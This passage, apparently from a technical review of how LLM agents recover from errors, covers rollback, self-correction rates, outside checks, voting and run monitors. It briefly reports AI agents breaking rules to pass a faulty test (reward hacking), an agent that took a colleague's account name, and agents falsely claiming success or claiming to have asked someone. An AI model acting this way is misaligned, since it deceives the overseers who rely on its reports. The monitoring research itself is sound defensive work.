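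Adding the note mattered more than keeping the failed call. At 30 moments taken from real coding sessions, doing both raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the ordinary record in both models tested. Keeping the call rather than removing it raised the share by 12 points in one model and 4 in the other, and the 4-point difference could be due to chance. In practice, the harness has to recognize the kind of error before it can give such advice. On one benchmark, Woo and colleagues' rules gave the right advice for only 30% of visible errors.

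A note also helps more if it contains the correction. In Pakhomov and colleagues' grid task, a note with only the correct value raised the share of correct squares by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for a note that also described the mistake. A note that identified the mistake but gave no replacement had no clear effect. Such notes need careful wording, because a single sentence can also encourage wrong actions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of agents working alone broke the rules to pass a faulty programming test, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork. Vaid traced the difference to a line in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

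At least for small models, these results favor the compromise of replacing the exact text of a failed call with an accurate description and adding the correction if the harness knows it. The description also has to include anything the call changed outside the context.

### Returning to a checkpoint

Deleting text from an agent's context does not undo the agent's changes to files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a checkpoint of both the context and the files in the agent's workspace before each model call. An agent that judges itself stuck can list earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files to that point and adds the note.

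The researchers tested it on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. When an agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has not met. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. In the table, "continue" means the agent keeps working from the current state, and "restart" means it starts again from the original files with notes on all earlier failures. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

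| Model and harness | Continue | Restart | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 62.2 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 33.7 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4, FnCallAgent | 58.5 | not tested | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4, CodeAgent | 67.1 | not tested | 82.9 |

In one task, going back part of the way worked better than starting over. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. With a wrong setting, the catalog program overwrote them. The agent that continued after the error could not recreate the six files exactly. The agent that restarted got them back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

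MettleBench suits this method because many of its tasks involve operations that destroy data, and its feedback shows the agent when it is stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 83.1% with AgentRewind, 78.7% by continuing and 70.8% by restarting. The difference between AgentRewind and continuing was four tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on MettleBench with one part of the system removed at a time. When the system didn't restore the files, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for an agent that never goes back. The agent then had a history from before the error and files from after it, the kind of mismatch that also hurt agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' edited histories. Without the note, success was 51.2%, probably because the agent returned to an old context with no reason to act differently. When the files went back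 but the context did not, success was 65.9%, only slightly better than never going back.

### What a rollback can't undo

AgentRewind restores only the workspace files, so it can't undo a network request, a payment or a message. In the renaming run, a rollback would have removed the record of the renaming from the agent's context but left the account under the name Alex Turner. The agent might then have searched the directory for Alex, found its own account and written to itself.

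A rollback therefore needs a list of outside effects that the rollback itself does not erase. Some of these effects have a compensating action, such as refunding a payment or sending a correction to a message. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual framework, includes both rollback and compensation. It requires recovery to restore the stored state and also the context and memory that the model will read next.

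Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a bad plan. If the agent adopted the plan at step 10 and noticed trouble at step 60, returning to step 50 restores the plan too. This may be common, since faults in Wang, Wen and colleagues' audit of failed runs usually surfaced long after they occurred. The note about the failed attempt is a weak safeguard, because the agent that misjudged the situation also writes the note. If the agent blames the wrong cause, every later attempt starts with that false explanation.

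### Choosing a memory length

A developer can find the shortest usable window by examining a few dozen successful runs. For each step, the developer records which earlier steps supplied something it needed, such as a file path, a test result or a decision, and how far back they were. For example, of 100 such uses, 85 might go back eight steps or fewer, ten might go back to the instructions or to facts fixed early on, and five might go back to the contents of files.

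The window can cover about eight steps instead of the last 15 if the harness inserts the instructions and fixed facts before every step and keeps the file paths so that the agent can reopen the files. An agent may also use information without leaving a visible trace, so the developer should restore some saved situations, remove the older steps and check whether the next actions get worse.

The next stage is to try several windows and measure two error rates for each, one with a clean context and one with a planted error in it. If e is the error rate with a clean context and c is the chance of a correct step after an error, the fixed-memory formula gives the mean recovery time T. A clean stretch lasts 1/e steps and ends with an error, and the recovery that follows contains (1 − c)T more errors. The overall error rate is therefore

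[1 + (1 − c)T] / (1/e + T)

The following measurements are invented:

| Steps kept | Error rate, clean context | Error rate after an error | Mean recovery in steps | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 30% | 17 | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 12% | 22 | 7% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 72 | 8% |

The shortest window gives the quickest recovery but by far the most errors, because the agent lacks information it needs. Going from 10 steps to 20 makes the agent slightly more reliable after an error but keeps each error in the context much longer. The two longer windows give such similar results that the developer should compare them on whole tasks. That comparison should include a check of the files and accounts the agent has changed, because the formula counts only errors in new steps.

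## Correcting a step before later steps build on it

Shortening the context limits how long an agent keeps reading a mistake, but correcting the mistake at once prevents later steps from building on it. The model can review its own work, the harness can check a step with a program or compare several versions of the step, and developers can train a model to recover from mistakes.

### When another round of self-correction helps

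In self-correction, a model reads its own answer and either keeps it or changes it. Let a be the share of answers that are right before this review, c the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after one round is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

The round gains (1 − a)c and loses a·d, so it helps only if

c / d > a / (1 − a)

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proposes running another round of self-correction only if c/d exceeds the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, where c is the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer and d is the chance that it spoils a right one. At 50% accuracy, c/d must exceed 1. At 90%, it must exceed 9, because there are nine right answers the model might spoil for each wrong one it might correct.

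If c and d stay constant, this is the same two-state chain as before, with rounds of review in place of steps, and accuracy moves toward c/(c + d). If c is 0.30, accuracy approaches 93.8% when d is 0.02 and 85.7% when d is 0.05. A model that starts at 90% therefore gets better in the first case and worse in the second, although it corrects wrong answers at the same rate in both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it with eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, which closely matched the results. By their formula, if an outside check stops the model from changing right answers, d is zero and accuracy tends to 100%.

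That last result assumes that the model can eventually correct every wrong answer. If instead it has a 60% chance of correcting each answer in one half of them in each round, and no chance with the other half, c is 30% in the first round but only 17% in the second, because most of the answers that are still wrong are ones it can't correct. Something similar seems to happen with programs. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repaired their own code, and recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

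Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general questions. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and made no difference for o4-mini. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy because they changed more than about 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones (d). Under the rule, this threshold is higher for a model that corrects a larger share of its wrong answers (c). At 90% accuracy, a d of 0.5% cancels a c of 4.5%, so a threshold this low suggests that the models seldom corrected their wrong answers.

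Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it. Its d fell from 2% to zero, and instead of losing 6.2 points, it gained 0.2. But it corrected hardly any wrong answers, and Liu and Meng think raising c probably requires training.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule and points out that it is strict for accurate models. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 19, so a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers becomes less accurate even if it corrects every wrong one (c = 1). Reitich also reworks a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right answers to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. In another version of the test, GPT-4 revised only the wrong answers and finished with 195 right.

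The two rates depend on what the model reads during the review. In one of Reitich's experiments, small models answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled only 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

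Two papers on mathematics problems report both rates for several methods. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, as a baseline. *BiVerify* (2026) compares its method, which combines forward and backward verification, with ProgCo, an older method that uses programs. The last column of the table is c/(c + d), the accuracy above which the method would do more harm than good if its rates stayed the same.

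| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | 72% |
| Self-Refine | 17.3% | 4.5% | 79% |
| BiVerify | 40.3% | 4.1% | 91% |

All three raised accuracy in these tests, but the models started with only 42% to 46% of answers right. The methods changed right answers to wrong ones at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in how many wrong answers they fixed.

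Most of an agent's steps are right, so routine review can introduce more errors than it fixes. If 97% of steps are right, review raises accuracy only when its chance of correcting a wrong step (c) is more than about 32 times its chance of spoiling a right one (d). With c = 0.30 and d = 0.05, reviewing every step would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. If a failing test or an odd result picks out steps that are right only half the time, the same review would raise the accuracy of those steps by 12.5 points. An agent should therefore save its reviews for steps it has reason to doubt.

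### The self-correction blind spot

Models correct few of their own errors partly because they treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer anyway:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

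A value of 0 means the model handles its own errors as well as a user's, and 1 means it never recovers from its own. Because the error is the same in both cases, a model that corrects it for a user must have the knowledge to correct it for itself.

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason before answering, on questions ranging from 1 + 1 to mathematics problems with several steps. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found a similar contrast between a false claim presented as the model's own thought and the same claim presented as someone else's.

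Planted errors exaggerate how much this matters in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as text from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. But every case contained an error, so the result measures only c in the self-correction rule. To judge whether an agent should add "Wait" after every step, we also need d, the rate at which the word makes a model abandon a right answer.

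Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In a collection of answers written by a reasoning model, the typical answer contains 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui also examined the internal states of two smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The states differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the model's own text or the user's. When Tsui shifted the states toward the pattern for errors in the user's text, the models corrected more of their own errors. The word "Wait" barely shifts the states in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

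### The SPARC theory

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, called SPARC. They treat the model's internal state as a list of numbers that changes at each step. A matrix for each step describes how a small disturbance alters the state at the next. The product of these matrices, F, describes what remains of the disturbance at the end. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks, in the long run, each time F is applied. They state that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that errors do not fade.

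Two text models trained only on example answers had measured ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two models trained with reinforcement learning had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit the theory, but with only two models in each group, any other quantity that differs between the two kinds of training would also fit.

The theory has serious gaps. A disturbance may fade from the internal state while the wrong answer remains in the text, so fading does not mean the error has been corrected. The theory also assumes that the internal state passes from one step of the text to the next. In a standard language model, the state it describes passes from layer to layer while the model processes one token. The model uses information from earlier tokens through a separate mechanism called attention.

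The result about "Wait" is weaker still. Let κ be the relative size of the change that such a word makes to the state. Petrova and Vejsiu state that the word triggers self-correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

but their proof arrives at the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it vacuous. Yet that is the only range in which their theory allows a blind spot. Their check against Tsui's result for "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, where there should be nothing to cure. They also give 64.5% as the average blind spot of their four text models before any remedy, which is Tsui's figure for 14 other models. Their own four measurements average 36%.

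SPARC suggests it is worth measuring whether a disturbance grows or shrinks as the model continues. But Tsui's explanation has much better support, because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the training data.

### Checks from outside the model

A program that checks a step can catch errors the model would miss in its own work. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available or after large-scale training. It found no earlier work in which prompting a model to give feedback on its own answers was enough to correct them on general tasks.

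*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's mathematics while the model is still writing. The program calculates both sides of each finished equation, using sample values for any variables. If the two sides differ, it stops the model, deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, and adds a sentence that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values. The model then continues. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

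They tested three open models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

A check took about 25 milliseconds, and the models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. The program interrupted the models so quickly that it deleted 16 tokens or fewer on average. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, but only for answers in which the program found an error.

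Those gains are modest for answers with a proven mistake. After an error is found, the model still has to repair the step and finish the problem. Most of Qwen3-30B's gain came from problems it already solved in only some attempts. Knowing the exact location of an error may also not be enough. In Li (2025), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, every model did worse when told where its error was. Elimelech and colleagues also supplied the two conflicting values, which may help explain the difference, but nobody has directly compared messages with and without those values.

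The program checks each equation separately, so it can't detect that the model has misread the problem or chosen a bad approach. In the account-renaming run, a similar program would have confirmed that each action worked but missed the false premise behind those actions.

A simple calculation shows what matters most in a check. Suppose a step is right with probability p. The check lets a wrong step pass with probability m and rejects a right one with probability f, and the agent tries again until a step passes. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is

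(1 − p)m / [(1 − p)m + p(1 − f)]

If each step has a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9) and there is no check, the chance of 100 right steps in a row is about 0.003%. Suppose a check rejects 5% of right steps (f = 0.05) and the agent retries every rejected step. The chance is then 10% if the check misses 20% of wrong steps, and 79% if it misses only 2%. With the 2% miss rate, raising f to 20% lowers the chance only to 76%, and the agent needs an average of 1.4 attempts per step instead of 1.2. So when steps are easy to retry, a strict check that sometimes rejects good work is better than a lenient one.

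The formula assumes that the check has some chance of catching each error. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) instead divides errors into those a checker can detect and those it can't. If a model errs on 10% of items and the checker can't detect 30% of those errors, then 3% of all items have errors that the checker will miss. Better handling of the rejected items can't by itself bring the error rate below 3%. A program's tests have this weakness when they cover only part of what the program should do.

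When to check a step also depends on whether the agent can undo it. An agent can compile and test code after writing it, then undo the changes if they fail. A message or payment needs a check before it goes out, because it may be impossible to undo. In the renaming run, the harness could have checked the new name against the staff directory and blocked the agent from taking a colleague's name. A rule like this catches only mistakes that someone anticipated, but it works even if the agent notices nothing wrong.

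### Voting over a million steps

When no program can check a step, the harness can ask a model for the same step several times and compare the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the paper's system, MAKER, made all of them correctly.

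MAKER starts a fresh context for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and writes the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Like a receiver that delays its decisions, it waits for more evidence before later moves depend on the result. Earlier mistakes can influence the model only if a wrong position has won a vote.

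To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on the same answer. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every vote turns it into a series in which the wrong answer wins by k, and this is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

The chance that all s steps are right is this value raised to the power s. With p = 0.999, a million moves without voting would almost certainly contain about a thousand errors. Voting with k = 2 raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and k = 3, which MAKER used, raises it to 99.9%.

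The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is just over three for k = 3 and p = 0.999. The whole puzzle therefore took at least three million model calls. Each increase of k by one divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), here 999, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s·ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

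Costs would rise steeply if each call covered many moves, because votes would then count together only if they agreed on the whole sequence. With p = 0.99, the run would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call, and about 150 times as much with 500. For the same reason, the choice of model depends on its price and its accuracy on single steps, not on how well it handles long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, over more advanced ones.

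The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each move has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes, and a short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. An agent that edits code or writes to coworkers has many acceptable next steps, and two good ones may look completely different. Voting helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where every vote came from a model that had read the same faulty history.

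### When votes share an error

Voting favors the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time on average, but only 40% of the time on one kind of step, where it otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win (k = 3), the right answer wins that step 23% of the time. With k = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes failure on that step more likely, and one such step is enough to ruin a run.

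The right answer can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over many different answers. Anyone setting up a vote therefore has to ask whether the same mistake keeps coming back. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) analyzes votes with a fixed number of samples and finds that repeated wrong answers shape the result. It also describes how to save calls by stopping as soon as the remaining votes can't change the winner. Neither an early stop nor a clear majority is evidence that the winner is right.

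Meyerson and colleagues saw signs that votes tended to be wrong on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened far more often when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Accuracy dropped to about 90% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens, apparently because the model had become confused. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, and asked again. Even so, one step took 18 rounds to decide.

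A small trial can miss errors that a model tends to repeat on the same step. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it never got the same step wrong both times. That result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 300 such steps in the full puzzle. The team suggests rewording the question or using different models to make errors less alike. These changes help only if the source of the error varies too, so they may not help when every model reads the same false statement in a file.

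### Why models get little practice at recovery

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token from text that other people wrote. In use, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, which can include kinds of mistakes that the training text may never have contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Robotics has the same problem. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. If it learns to steer from a good driver who stays in the middle of the road, it never sees what to do at the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, as a result, a task twice as long can produce four times as many wrong steps. Suppose a task has T steps and the learner's error rate is ε in the situations that the expert meets. In the worst case, the first error takes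 the learner somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong. An error at the first step then leads to T wrong steps, an error at the second leads to T − 1, and so on. Together, these possibilities add about εT²/2 to the expected number of wrong steps. The general bound is T²ε.

This can happen even if the learner stays equally accurate at each step. Suppose the task is to write the same digit, 0 or 1, a hundred times. The learner copies its previous digit, but with probability 0.001 it slips and writes the other one. If the previous digit were always correct, it would average 0.1 wrong digits per run. When it copies its own output, it averages 4.7, because one slip makes every later digit wrong until another slip reverses it. In the terms used earlier, this is step recovery without task recovery.

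The bound improves if two things change. First, measure ε in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Second, suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert then takes over. The total extra cost is at most

u·T·ε

which grows in proportion to T as long as u stays the same. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first bound is 10. If the expert can make up for any mistake at a cost of three steps, the second bound is 0.3. But if a mistake can spoil the entire rest of the task, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. Training can teach a learner to steer back onto the road, but not to restore the only copy of a deleted file.

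Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), makes the learner accurate in the situations it reaches itself:

1. Train the learner on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the learner do the task and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

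In DAgger, the learner's mistakes determine which training examples it gets. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

DAgger also answers part of the objection from LeCun's defender that recovery would take too many training examples, because the learner only needs examples for the mistakes it tends to make. DAgger is hard to apply to agents because an expert has to work out the right next action after hundreds of steps, and do it again for new runs each time the agent changes.

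### Training language models to recover

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert at every step. It rewards attempts that end well, including those where the model made mistakes and corrected them, so the model gets practice at recovery. This practice may be one reason that the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment withstood a history full of errors. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply, though, because a reward at the end doesn't show which action would have been right.

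Ordinary training on examples can also teach recovery if the examples contain mistakes and corrections. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning in which a model works through a problem and revises its ideas. More than 98% of them had nothing to do with mathematics, but the blind spot shrank on all three sets of test questions:

| Test questions | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Right answers after its own error, once trained |
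|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% | 62% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 35% | 36% |
| Harder mathematics | 89% | 21% | 23% |

On average, the blind spot fell by 76%. The effect carried over to mathematics, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new facts. The last column shows that a model with a small blind spot can still recover poorly. On the harder problems, the trained model reached the right answer only 23% of the time after its own error, and not much more often (30%) when the error came from a user.

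Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in S²R. They first train a model on examples in which it verifies and corrects its own answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the verification and correction effective. Training could also include the outside checks described above. Elimelech and colleagues, whose models had no practice in responding to the algebra program's messages, propose training models to make better use of them.

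The behavior that training rewards matters as much as whether the model trains on its own mistakes. If every example contains an error, a model may learn to change right answers too, which raises d as well as c. Including examples in which the model checks a right answer and keeps it would guard against this.

Errors that the checker can't detect are harder to deal with. If training rewards whatever passes the check, it rewards these errors too. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* compares a model that learns only from corrections to its rejected answers with one that also trains on its own accepted answers. In the paper's calculation, the second model ends up with more undetected errors, because each round of training reinforces the ones that passed the check.

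## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop it

Some errors pass all the checks on individual steps, so a harness also needs a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can be a simple rule, a small trained model or a large general-purpose one. It has to detect a burst of errors while a reset, a new plan or a person can still save the task, without interrupting many runs that would have succeeded.

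There may be little time to intervene before a run's failure is decided. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs by having the agent continue from different points and measuring how often it still succeeds. The step that decided the failure came a median of 28% of the way through the run. Some warnings come far too late to catch a step that early. In 15 failed runs, the sign that *Strained Coherence* (2026) looks for in an agent's reasoning first appeared a median of 84% of the way through.

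### Warning signs and how they mislead

The easiest warning sign to detect is a repeated action. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating a tool call and getting the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. But the loops may not have caused the failures, since hard tasks may produce both. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid loops cut the share of tasks with one from 57.3% to 6.1%, yet success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some repeats are also legitimate, as when an agent checks whether a long job has finished. A check for exact repeats also misses an agent that keeps rewording the same useless search.

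Failed tests are a more direct sign, but an agent that is fixing a bug normally sees failing tests before it succeeds, and passing tests may cover too little. Of the 47 failed coding runs, 40 showed an explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. The other seven showed no such sign, and in most of them the agent submitted a patch that didn't fix the problem.

A monitor can also compare the agent's claims with its observations. In the account-renaming run, the agent claimed to have asked Alex, but the log showed that the message went to someone else. Failed runs often contain such evidence, but the monitor has to match each claim to the relevant observations, some of which may be out of date. Omissions are even harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a run with a missing step looks like ordinary tool use.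 It cites a test of five judges and five prompts in which no judge-prompt combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at recognizing false reports of success.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor predictor of failure until the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), stated confidence halfway through web research runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.560, compared with 0.680 for another model that read the record of the run. At the end, the AUROC was 0.933 for stated confidence and 0.806 for the other model.

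### How well judges find the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues gave six large models complete records of runs and asked them to find the first wrong step in each. The last two columns of the table cover the easier task of judging whether a software run contained any mistake.

| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, computer use | Software runs with a mistake that it flagged | Flagged software runs that had a mistake |
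|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

Newer models may do better, but these judges could see how each run continued, which a live monitor can't. GPT-5.5 still placed the mistake within three steps of where it occurred in 48.7% of software runs, which could be accurate enough for a harness that goes back a few steps further than the judge suggests.

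Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. But their detection scores look high partly because so many runs in the benchmark contained a mistake. The scores are F1, which combines the shares in the last two columns. The best judge scored 88.2% on computer use and 69.9% on software. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 85.7% and 67.5%.

### The Scout verifier

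Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. They used 1,904 software and computer-use runs that people had already labelled. Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation of the human labels for each run, and Scout first learned to reproduce these explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Scout for labels that matched the human ones.

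Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from simply accepting every step. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout accepted by the share of wrong steps that it caught. On runs with a mistake, a model that called every step correct would therefore score zero, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it 0.5. The product made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on the right verdict for the whole run. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges on 258 runs kept out of training.

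Scout then chose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised success from 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight of the 89 tasks. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose instead gave 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%, although another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% with single attempts.

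A verifier choosing among finished runs can check how each attempt ended, and a wrong choice does no harm if the other attempts also failed. A live monitor has to judge a single run before it finishes, and a false alarm can stop a run that would have succeeded. But choosing requires several complete runs, which is expensive, and it is safe only if the attempts can't affect anything outside their own workspaces. This rules out attempts that send real emails, for example.

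*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) estimated the most that two approaches could improve three models' success rates on a set of factual questions. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised success rates by 7 to 11 percentage points. Correcting runs in progress would have raised them by 4 to 8 points, even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail.

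### A rule for adding up weak warnings

One flag from an unreliable monitor means little, but several together may justify an alarm. The rule below uses the cumulative sum test, a standard statistical method. Its application to agents and the calculations are original.

Suppose that an agent is either working normally, with errors on 3.0% of steps, or in a burst, with errors on 40.4%. These are Rahman and colleagues' error rates for software agents after a correct step and after a wrong one. After each step, the monitor adds to a running score

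ln(chance of this label in a burst / chance of this label in normal work)

and resets the score to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the score reaches ln 100, or about 4.6, which means that the recent labels are at least 100 times as likely in a burst.

If every label is right, a wrong step adds ln(0.404/0.030) = 2.60 and a correct step subtracts 0.49. Two errors in a row give 5.20, or odds of about 181 to 1, and trigger the alarm.

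Now suppose that the monitor catches only 30% of errors and also flags 5% of correct steps. The chance of a flag is

0.404 × 0.30 + 0.596 × 0.05 = 0.151 in a burst

0.030 × 0.30 + 0.970 × 0.05 = 0.0575 in normal work

A flag is then only 2.6 times as likely in a burst as outside one. Each flag adds 0.97 to the score, and each step without a flag subtracts 0.10. Four flags in a row bring the evidence for a burst to 48 to 1, and a fifth brings it to 125 to 1. The flags don't have to be consecutive, because the score falls so slowly between them.

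| | Perfect labels | Weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or flags in a row that trigger an alarm | 2 | 5 |
| Mean time to detect a lasting burst | 6 steps | about 70 steps |
| Mean time between false alarms in normal work | about 550 steps | several thousand steps |

A 70-step delay is longer than most of the software runs Rahman and colleagues studied. If the monitor caught 60% of errors and flagged 2% of correct steps, the delay would fall to about 15 steps.

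The calculation assumes that a burst lasts until someone intervenes. In the two-state model with the same error rates, a burst ends after 1.7 steps on average, too soon for even a perfect monitor to do much about it. The rule is therefore useful mainly against long bursts and runaway failure. It also doesn't show whether earlier errors are causing the new ones or the task has become hard.

### False alarms in long runs

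A monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer run. Even with perfect labels, the rule would raise one in about one in six normal runs of 100 steps. To keep the same rate in runs of 1,000 steps, the threshold has to rise by about ln 10, or 2.3. The higher threshold delays detection by three steps with perfect labels and by about 40 with the weak monitor.

The probability of a burst also depends on how common bursts are. If the agent is in a lasting burst only 1% of the time, then after two errors in a row a burst is less than twice as likely as normal work, even if the labels give odds of 100 to 1.

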